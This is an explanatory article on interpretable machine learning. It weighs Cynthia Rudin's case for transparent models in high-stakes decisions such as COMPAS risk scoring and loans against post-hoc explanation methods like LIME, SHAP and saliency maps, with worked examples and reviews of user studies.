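# Inherently interpretable models versus post-hoc explanation of black boxes

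## Two ways to understand a model's decisions

A predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case and returns a guess about something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years. In machine learning, people choose the function's general form and collect past cases with known outcomes. An algorithm then trains the model by adjusting the function's numbers, called parameters, until its guesses fit those outcomes. When a bank or court later acts on the model's output, the person affected will usually want to know why the model produced it. There are two broad ways to provide an answer. The builders can restrict the model's form from the start so that people can read its computation as the explanation. Such a model is called inherently interpretable, or transparent. Alternatively, the builders can train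 whichever model predicts best and then run a separate method that produces an account of it, called a post-hoc explanation.

How hard it is to build a readable model depends heavily on the data. Structured data are tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age, income or number of prior offences. Raw inputs are pixels, sound or text, whose individual elements mean little alone. Nobody can tell from one dark grey pixel whether a photograph shows a dog. A model for raw inputs therefore has to construct its own intermediate quantities, usually with a neural network, a stack of layers in which each unit adds up weighted outputs from the layer before and passes the sum through a simple function.

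Engineers often divide such a network into two parts. The backbone is the large part that turns raw input into features, which are numbers useful for the prediction. The head is the small last part that turns those features into the prediction. A person may well be able to read the head, which can be a single weighted sum, without knowing what any of the features stand for. In a dense model (an ordinary neural network), nearly all the weights are nonzero and nobody has imposed a readable structure on either part.

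### Two kinds of black box

People call a model a black box either because its function is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Some models are both. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, is the usual starting point for the case against explaining black boxes.

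Complexity and secrecy limit an outsider in different ways. Someone who can inspect a complicated model at least knows its input variables and the form of its function, and can start analyzing it. If a model is simple but secret, an outsider may not even be able to run it on a test case. Rudin points out that secrecy can also lead to complexity, because a rival could work out a very short formula from its outputs, which gives the company that owns it a reason to make it longer.

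Outsiders can do little to find out why a proprietary model seems wrong. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes an example from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google had replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a proprietary model from an outside company. That model rated the air "good" while other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The fault may have been in the formula or in its input data, but nobody outside the company could check.

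COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool from the US company Northpointe, now equivant, is the dominant example in this literature. Courts consult it when deciding on pretrial release, sentencing and parole (Rodà, 2025). According to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*, it was developed in 2004, has 137 items and takes about an hour per person. Some answers come from the defendant and some from criminal records, according to *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made the tool famous. COMPAS is still around, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study at a New Mexico jail, reports 43 scales in its core version.

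*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reconstructs from the company's documentation how the software calculates a risk score. The software first groups answers into subscales, such as history of violence or substance abuse. It multiplies each subscale, the defendant's age and the defendant's age at first arrest by a weight, then adds up the results. The company does not publish the weights. Finally, the software converts the total into a whole number from 1 (low risk) to 10 by comparing it with a local population. It produces separate scores for crime in general and for violent crime.

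A person could read a weighted sum of a few subscales if the weights were published. Rudin accordingly classes COMPAS as a black box because it is secret, not because it is complicated, and adds that experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), a rejoinder to Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, reports the company's claim that the tool is logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on a small set of transformed inputs. Northpointe also objected that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables and scoring, to which Rudin, Wang and Coker replied that the agency is not the defendant. Under a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a defendant's presentence report has to carry a notice that the company has invoked the tool's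 proprietary nature to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.

COMPAS, the usual example in arguments against opaque machine learning, is probably neither machine learning nor hard to follow, which limits what the example can prove. Publishing its formula would be enough to show how it works, but most readers would learn little from the millions of weights in a dense model.

### One loan, two accounts

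Consider an applicant whom a bank has turned down. If the bank uses an inherently interpretable model, it might be the one that Rudin gives as an illustration, which denies a loan whenever at least one of these lines is true (a "trade" is a credit account):

- the credit history is too short, and there is at least one bad past trade;
- there are at least four bad past trades;
- there is at least one recent delinquency, and a high percentage of the trades are delinquent.

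The applicant has a recent missed payment and a high share of delinquent accounts, so she meets the last line. That is the full reason for the refusal, because the model only checks these lines, and one true line is enough for a refusal whatever else is in her file. If the missed payment turns out to be a clerical mistake, she can work out for herself what the model would decide once the bank corrects it.

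Now suppose the bank uses a dense model with hundreds of inputs. The model again refuses the loan, and the bank needs a post-hoc method to explain why. One method fits a second, simpler model to copy the first one's decisions, and might show that people who are behind on current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. Another searches for changes to the application that would have led to approval. Rudin imagines two such answers for the same applicant. She could cut her debt by $5,000 and raise her savings by half, or she could find a job that pays $500 more a week. Both answers can be correct, but the bank has no good way of knowing which change she would find easier, and neither answer explains how the model reached its decision.

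The letter she receives could contain the words "recent delinquency on your accounts" in both cases. Those words are part of the calculation in the three lines, but with the dense model they come from outside it. Someone then has to check separately whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed.

### Rudin's thesis

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable models instead, but she limits this claim to high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* traces the field's habits to low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one false positive or false negative may be too many.

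She has not found a domain that needs a black box, after working on applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk, but she does not rule out that one exists. She also has no objection to analysts training opaque models during development to learn what accuracy is attainable. She suggests a policy that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

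Against the practice of training a black box and then explaining it, she has five complaints:

- The trade-off that people assume between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, particularly for structured data.
- A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, since one that was could simply replace it.
- Many explanations make no sense, or leave out too much to show what the model did with its information.
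- A black box often makes it hard to combine a risk estimate with facts from outside the database.
- A black box with an explanation attached can make the path to a decision so complicated that people easily slip.

Questions about accuracy and faithfulness need experiments. The complaints about outside facts and human error concern what happens when officials use a model, and much of the work of assessing them can be done by thinking through cases.

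### Facts outside the database

Suppose a judge deciding on pretrial release has a COMPAS score of 6 for the defendant. She also knows that the defendant has just joined a drug treatment programme, which the database doesn't record. She has no unit for judging how much the programme should lower the score, because she can't see how many points each factor adds. If she could see that, for instance, each prior arrest adds one point and being under 25 adds two, she could ask whether the programme offsets about one arrest, and if so lower the score by one point.

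According to Rudin and colleagues, a judge who gives up on combining the score with her own judgment can ignore the score, but then the decision rests on her discretion alone, which is also a black box. If she instead follows the score closely, a number meant only as advice determines the decision, even though neither she nor the defendant understands it.

A judge may not know what a risk score already covers. COMPAS risk scores, for example, leave out the current charge. Rudin and colleagues cite a man in the records of Broward County, Florida, who was charged with kidnapping, had no prior crimes, and received a score of 1. Judges are instructed to account for the seriousness of the charge themselves, but Rudin thinks many of them may not know this. The mistake would be easy to make, because the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's profile of COMPAS lists "current charge" among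 the domains the tool includes.

Still, a judge's ignorance of what the score covers is a weak reason to demand a transparent model, because a one-line notice could explain the coverage while the company kept its formula secret. To weigh the treatment programme on the same scale as an arrest, the judge does need to see the weights, but this argument supports point scores more than readable models in general. The three loan lines above are readable but contain no points, so a loan officer who knows something extra in the applicant's favour has no scale on which to weigh it.

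The argument is also not backed by measurement, since neither Rudin's paper nor the rejoinder reports a trial in which judges made better adjustments with a readable score than with an opaque one. The rejoinder raises the option of limiting what judges may do, for example by letting outside facts lower the estimate but never raise it. This is some sign that Rudin and colleagues do not expect visible weights to be enough by themselves.

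### Errors on long forms

The complaint about human slips comes with some arithmetic. Rudin puts the number of factors in COMPAS at more than 130 and supposes that the people who type them in get 1% of entries wrong. If the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries is clean with probability $0.99^{130} \approx 0.27$, and so

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

If each of a form's 130 entries had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. Rudin puts it more cautiously, at more than one in two. Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that such a rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every person's questionnaire, because about 37% of forms would have two or more.

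The 1% error rate is an assumption, and the company disputes the figure of 130 entries. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a January 2018 study that gave the number of inputs as 137, maintains that most of those items serve a separate assessment of a person's needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Those six inputs presumably require more than six entries on the form, because a single subscale can draw on a dozen answers. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues concede that the violent-crime score depends on at most 26 of the 137 variables. With 26 entries, the share of forms with at least one error relevant to that score falls from 73% to about 23%. For a model that needed only age, sex and number of prior offences, it would be about 3%, so a shorter form still reduces errors, but by less than the 73% figure suggests.

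The difficulty of proving an error afterwards is arguably worse than the error itself. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong entry on his form only after the decision, and according to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get it changed because he could not show that the entry had affected the score. Researchers face the same difficulty. In the Broward County data, Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and a violence score of 1, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges, among them armed robbery. According to the company's documentation, this should be impossible unless somebody entered the inputs wrongly or the formula omitted them. Rudin and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether these scores are errors.

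Data-entry errors can also happen with a simple public formula. In California, somebody mistyped a criminal-history variable into a simple, transparent scoring system, and the defendant went free before trial and murdered a bystander. When a formula has few inputs, each one affects the prediction more, so a single wrong entry can do more damage. But if the formula is public, anyone holding the file can recalculate the score and find the mistake. A post-hoc explanation of a black box may not help find such mistakes, and it leaves the staff with two models to troubleshoot.

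But recalculating a score does not strictly require a readable model. Rodríguez could have made his case with access to the software, by running the score again with the entry corrected. That would work just as well for a dense model nobody understands. A good part of what went wrong with COMPAS therefore counts against secrecy and long questionnaires rather than complicated models. The case against such models has to rest more on the claims about accuracy and faithfulness, and Rudin is most confident about accuracy where the data are structured. Does her thesis hold for the structured data she had in mind, such as loan, parole and medical records? Does any of it apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which take in raw text and respond to whatever a user asks?

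## What makes a model transparent

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues against using a model's type to decide whether it is transparent, as people often do when they count linear models and decision trees as readable and neural networks as unreadable. It argues that "transparent" has at least three meanings, and that a model can satisfy one without satisfying another.

### Three senses of transparency

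A model is *simulatable* if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" for a node in a decision tree. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. For a linear model, a weighted sum of its inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best set of weights, even for unseen data. Lipton wrote that researchers did not understand why the training procedures for deep networks worked and could not guarantee that they would work on a new problem.

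The table applies these tests to four models. The decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, with 20 questions before each answer. The neural network is dense and has millions of weights. All the models except the neural network use named columns, such as age or income, as inputs.

| Model | Can a person work through it? | Does each part have a stated meaning? | Are there guarantees about training? |
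|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, 10,000 terms | No | Yes | Yes, under conditions |
| Decision tree, 20 levels | One prediction, but not the whole tree | Yes | Few, with the usual methods |
| Dense neural network | No | The inputs at most | Few |

A linear model with 10,000 terms has the same form as one with five, and each weight is just as easy to describe. But someone who needed five seconds per term would take about 14 hours to calculate one prediction. A decision tree can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to survey, yet need only 20 yes-or-no questions for any single prediction. Lipton therefore suggested that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of a single calculation.

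Neural networks are also opaque partly because of their size. A network with two inputs and three units in one middle layer has 13 parameters, and a patient person could work through it with a calculator. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a very large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The 13-parameter network is also evidence against the claim in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that any simulatable model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent. A person can calculate the network's output without knowing what its three middle units represent. They can also calculate the output of a five-term linear model without knowing what its terms represent, if the column names have been replaced with codes. The claim is true only if the definition of simulatability already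 includes decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

Linear models can even be less decomposable than neural networks. Lipton points out that networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to reach similar accuracy, and people may be unable to say what those inputs mean. The network's advantage seems small, because it constructs its own features internally, and nobody has named those either.

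Even a clearly labeled weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Without those inputs, vaccination may partly indicate frailty. The weight still accurately describes what the model computes, but a reader who takes it for the vaccine's effect has misread it.

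Algorithmic transparency matters least to someone like the refused loan applicant, because a proof about training doesn't explain why she was refused. The guarantee is also limited, because if a linear model has more terms than training cases, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well unless the builders add a further constraint. Rudin notes that strongly correlated columns can also lead to very different linear models with the same performance.

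Later papers often use "transparent" differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) both apply it to the process that turns input into output, and the 2026 paper requires only that the mathematics be open to scrutiny. Any neural network with published weights would seem to meet that requirement, so this definition excludes little besides secret models.

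### Interpretability as a constraint

Rudin thinks interpretability depends on the domain, so no single definition can serve all purposes. Usually, though, the builders of an interpretable model constrain its form so that it is useful to someone or obeys something they know about the domain. They might require that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise, that each input makes a separate contribution to a sum, or that predictions are consistent with the laws of physics. For structured data, Rudin often favours sparsity, which means using few terms, because people can handle at most seven things at once, give or take two. She thinks sparsity makes no sense for images, at least when the terms are pixels.

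She also treats interpretability as a matter of degree. In a fully transparent model, people understand how all the variables jointly produce the prediction. Other models are only lightly constrained. For example, a network with millions of weights might be built so that its estimate of someone's risk never falls when their missed payments rise. A reader would know that about the network but couldn't follow the rest of how it works.

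This flexibility is useful in practice because a doctor and a bank regulator want to know different things. But it complicates Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator would have to say how constrained a model must be to count as interpretable. Otherwise, a company could call its network interpretable because of that one fact about missed payments.

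### Short reasons from a long rule set

Rudin even accepts models that are too large for anyone to read as a whole. If the three-line loan model grew to hundreds of lines, the bank would still only have to show a refused applicant one line that was true of her. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* would not call such a model simulatable, because a person cannot work out the decision by thought alone when there are very many simple rules. Both views are partly right, since a person can check a refusal quickly without understanding the whole model at once.

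A loan model's refusals can be easier to check than its approvals. Suppose the model has 300 lines with two conditions each, and refuses anyone who meets both conditions on any line. An applicant can check a refusal by confirming two facts, but to check an approval, someone has to find a false condition in every line. Rudin assumes that the bank has to justify only its refusals, which is reasonable for loans. A court that had to give reasons for releasing defendants as well as for detaining them could not make the same assumption.

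One line may not be enough for the refused applicant either. If five lines are true of her, she can fix what made the first one true and the model will refuse her again. A regulator who wants to know how the model treats older applicants in general has to read every line, however short.

Builders can choose which of a model's decisions have short explanations. Rudin mentions falling rule lists, which a hospital could use to predict patient deaths. Such a list puts patients in a high-risk group after checking only a few conditions, and checks more to sort the others into low-risk groups.

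### Do people make better use of a readable model?

If usefulness to someone is part of what makes a model interpretable, experiments can check whether people do in fact use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. In dollars, the two-feature model was

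$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For ordinary apartments, those who were given a model also saw the same predictions, because the researchers had picked cases where the two models agreed after rounding. Any difference in behaviour between these participants therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

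Seeing a model's weights helped people predict its output when there were two weights, but not when there were eight. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its output more accurately than the other groups did (p < 0.001, so chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap). The second experiment repeated this with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels. People who saw all eight weights were the least accurate, behind even those who saw no weights. Eight is within the limit of seven plus or minus two, so staying within that limit does not guarantee that people can follow a model.

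On ordinary apartments, participants' own estimates were less accurate than the model's predictions, so they would have done better to copy it. Participants with the visible two-feature model didn't follow it significantly more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs (p = 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second). They reported more confidence in their model in the first experiment, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

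In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the apartments' prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured the fraction of the distance to the model's prediction that each person moved. Again they found no significant difference between the same two groups (p = 0.2). But the groups' models differed in both the number of features and whether the weights were visible, and the effects of these two differences could cancel out. An analysis that separates them finds an effect of visibility (p = 0.001), and the signs of the reported statistics suggest that people moved further toward a model whose weights they could see.

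In the most awkward result for advocates of transparency, people who could see the model's weights corrected its price for a made-up apartment less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003 in the first experiment, p < 0.001 in the second). The apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two-feature model priced it at about $1.5 million. The model overprices such layouts because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. All groups with a model gave higher estimates for the apartment than people without one. Seeing the weights made no significant difference on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000.

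The effect also depended on the procedure. It disappeared in the third experiment, where people had already committed to a price. In the fourth, with 800 people and only two-feature models, about half the participants saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the message, people who could see the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices (p < 0.001), but the difference was no longer significant among those who did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. But two weights and a constant are not much to take in, and perhaps a bad price looks more justified when people can see how it adds up. The message could have helped under either explanation.

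The fourth experiment bears on the judge who knows about a defendant's treatment programme and wants to adjust the risk score for it. Participants could see the number of bedrooms, which the model did not use, and half of them also knew exactly what the model added per bathroom. By Rudin's argument, that half was better placed to adjust the estimate, but when nobody drew their attention to the layout, they adjusted it less than the other participants did. This result goes against her argument, although the participants were laypeople paid a dollar to price apartments, not judges, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues stress that they tested one model in one domain.

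Visible weights did help the researchers, who used the weight of $350,000 per bathroom to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. They say this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor has time to study the weights and is looking for faults, whereas the participants were trying to guess a price. The experiments therefore count against the assumption that a decision-maker who sees the weights will decide better, but not against using readable models in auditing.

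Newer studies still do not support that assumption. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared people who used a transparent model to forecast bike demand with people who used a black box. The average error was about 6% lower with the transparent model (108.75 versus 115.90), but the difference was not statistically significant. It is also unclear which kind of readable model people understand best. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reports that earlier user studies conflict on whether rules or linear models are more helpful.

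### Being on the path is not enough

One can also define transparency without reference to readers, by where the interpretable components sit in the computation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to build language models that are interpretable by design. It counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them changes the output.

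A fairly good way to distinguish a transparent model from a post-hoc explanation is to edit it and see whether any decisions change. If a bank judges loan applications with a three-line model, editing the line about recent delinquency will change some of its decisions. But if the bank uses a dense model and edits a simpler one fitted to copy it, the dense model will still refuse the same people.

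But a part can be on the path without anybody understanding it. In a dense network, every weight that affects the output is on the path. The definition excludes those weights only through the word "interpretable", so it needs a separate test of interpretability, and Gao and colleagues concede that the field has no widely accepted one. Researchers mostly measure proxies such as sparsity, but a unit in a sparse model may still respond to several unrelated things.

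Mixture-of-experts models show the problem. In these models, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. An observer can record which sub-networks handled a word, and sending it to different ones could change the output. But Gao and colleagues note that builders of standard versions typically train the router to spread the work evenly, which gives no reason to expect that each sub-network has a job anyone could name.

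The criterion is also lenient about how much of the output must depend on the readable part. Gao and colleagues count a design as intrinsic even if information can flow around the readable part through a side channel, although they acknowledge that such a design loses some fidelity. Suppose a model's score is $0.1c + 0.9z$, where $c$ is a readable quantity, $z$ is an uninterpreted number from a side channel, and both vary over the same range. The model meets the criterion because changing $c$ changes the score, but someone who knew $c$ exactly still could not explain most of the scores.

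## How post-hoc explanations work and where they fail

A post-hoc explanation plays no part in producing the model's output, so it isn't guaranteed to describe what the model did. The most widely used methods, LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency maps, measure quite different things, and many of their failures come from mistaking one measurement for another.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any model that one can run, because it needs only inputs and outputs. Suppose a classifier has labelled a forum post "atheism" rather than "Christianity". To explain the label, the software takes these steps:

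1. It represents the post as a list of ones, one for each word that is present.
2. It makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, and sets the entries for those words to zero.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original post.
5. It selects a few words, perhaps ten, and finds the weighted sum of them that best fits the recorded outputs.

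The weights in that final sum are the explanation. If $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the linear model, $z$ a copy, $z'$ its list of ones and zeros, and $\pi_x(z)$ its closeness to the original post $x$, then the last step minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

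The user has to choose how many copies to make and how quickly the weights shrink with distance, but has no principled way to do so. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in the fitting process. The parts that LIME switches on and off can also be unsuitable. For images, these parts are patches, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches could never explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone isn't in any particular patch.

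### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the model's inputs, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction for this case and the model's average prediction. If $F$ is the set of all inputs, the share of input $i$ is

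$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the prediction one would expect from knowing only the inputs in $S$. The bracket is the change in that expectation when one also learns input $i$. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average over every order in which one could learn the inputs.

With two inputs there are only two orders. Suppose a model's average estimate of default risk is 10%. For one applicant, knowing only her missed payments raises the estimate to 20%, knowing only her debt raises it to 14%, and knowing both raises it to 40%. In percentage points, the shares are

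$$\phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(20-10)+(40-14)\bigr] = 18, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(14-10)+(40-20)\bigr] = 12.$$

Together they add up to the 30-point difference between the average and her estimate. With 20 inputs there would be more than a million combinations, so the software usually uses a sample of them.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of assigning additive shares that has three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, absent inputs get nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the shares are unique only once someone has chosen $v$. Most models cannot run with the debt missing, so the software has to fill it in. It can use the debts of people who resemble the applicant in the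 known inputs, which is how Lundberg and Lee define SHAP, or the debts of everyone in the data, which they offer as a simplification. If inputs are correlated, the two methods can give very different shares.

### Gradient saliency maps

A saliency map shows which pixels an image classifier is sensitive to. For each pixel $x_i$, the software calculates the derivative $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the score $S_c$ for class $c$ would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. It then displays the size of each derivative as brightness. The derivatives are the weights if the model is linear, but for a deep network they describe only the effect of very small changes to this particular image.

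Raw maps look noisy, and several variants are meant to improve them. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which produces much cleaner pictures.

A saliency map may accurately show which parts of an image a network uses, but it doesn't show how the network uses them. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

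### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. This objection would apply to every method of this kind. She adds that a surrogate (a simpler model fitted to copy a black box) that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, so people can trust neither the surrogate nor the black box. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that only a complete description of a model can usually be completely faithful, and ask only that an explanation be accurate near the case being explained.

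However, an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. If a network's risk estimate never falls when missed payments rise, saying so is true, but nobody could use that statement in place of the network. The same goes for "with $5,000 less debt, you would have been approved". Rudin's argument does apply to a surrogate offered as a replacement for the model, because a surrogate makes a prediction for every case and must differ from the original somewhere, unless the original was already simple. Partial claims may be true or false, so someone has to check each one.

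I would also worry less about the 10% of cases where a surrogate disagrees with the black box, since the bank can run both models on every applicant and identify those cases.

Errors are harder to catch in the other 90%, where a surrogate can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Rudin makes this point and considers it the more important one.

Suppose a model refuses a loan if the applicant missed a payment last year and approves it otherwise. For 95% of applicants, the bank's records show either both a missed payment and contact from a debt collector, or neither. A surrogate that refuses everyone contacted by a debt collector will therefore agree with the model 95% of the time. But if the bank tells an applicant that the debt collector was the reason, she can have that entry removed and the model will still refuse her. More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, but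 running the model once with the debt collector entry changed and the missed payment left alone would.

SHAP can make the same mistake, depending on how the software fills in missing inputs. Say that half of all applicants have A, half have B, and the model's output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. For an applicant with both, $v(\emptyset) = 0.5$ and $v(\{A\}) = v(\{A,B\}) = 1$. If the software fills in A from people with the same B, then $v(\{B\}) = 0.95$, and the shares are

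$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.95)\bigr] = 0.275, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.95-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.225.$$

B gets almost as much credit as A, although the model never uses B. If the software instead fills in A from all applicants, $v(\{B\})$ is 0.5, so A gets the full 0.5 and B gets nothing. The first pair of shares correctly reflects how much B helps someone guess the output, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which features the model uses.

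### The dispute over ProPublica's analysis

Rudin accuses ProPublica of this mistake in its investigation of COMPAS, the secret risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores, using race as one of the inputs, and reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for future crime of any kind, after adjusting for criminal history, reoffending, age and gender.

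According to Rudin, ProPublica built a surrogate that depended on race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. She thinks COMPAS may use no information about race beyond what age and criminal history carry. The scores seem to be nonlinear, and an analysis that gets the effect of age slightly wrong can attribute part of the error to race, because age and race are correlated in the data. She suggests this may have been the main flaw criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis.

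In ProPublica's defence, its article stated that race was not one of the questions on the COMPAS form. One can read the 45% figure as a claim about who receives high scores, which could matter to a court whatever the formula contains. ProPublica also reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. It found this by comparing scores with later arrests, which did not require a surrogate, so Rudin's objection does not affect that finding.

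Rudin is right that a regression on the scores cannot show what COMPAS computes, and a poor adjustment for age could also distort the 45% figure. But a formula that doesn't use race can still produce a racial disparity in outcomes, so evidence that COMPAS doesn't use race is not evidence against the disparity.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. The networks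 included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller ones trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser map based on a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. People could still make out a bird in its maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the correlation between the signed pixel values had dropped to zero almost at once. An analyst who judged the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

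Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a saliency map might reasonably highlight it for both a trained and a random network. They built tasks with known answers, such as pairs of photographs where only one determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Their evidence is mainly example maps, the kind Adebayo and colleagues warned about, but it weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation altogether.

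Neither paper shows that a method that passes is faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a newer type of image model, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This conclusion is too strong, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would also pass.

### When explanations disagree

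For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They then compared six methods (LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients) on two tabular datasets, one set of news texts and one set of images.

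The amount of disagreement varied a lot. On the news texts, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels. When asked how they resolve disagreements, 12 of 14 practitioners either relied on a personal rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or had no clear answer. The paper's figure of 86% comes from these answers, and 14 people is a small sample to generalize from.

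Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, suppose the model is $f = 2a + b$ and an applicant's $a$ is exactly average while their $b$ is 5 above average. The gradient ranks $a$ first, with 2 against 1. SHAP, if it treats the inputs as independent, multiplies each weight by the input's distance from its average and ranks $b$ first, with 5 against 0. Both rankings are correct, since $a$ has more effect per unit and $b$ accounts for why this applicant's output differs from the average. This becomes a problem when both rankings are labeled "feature importance" and the user has to choose between them.

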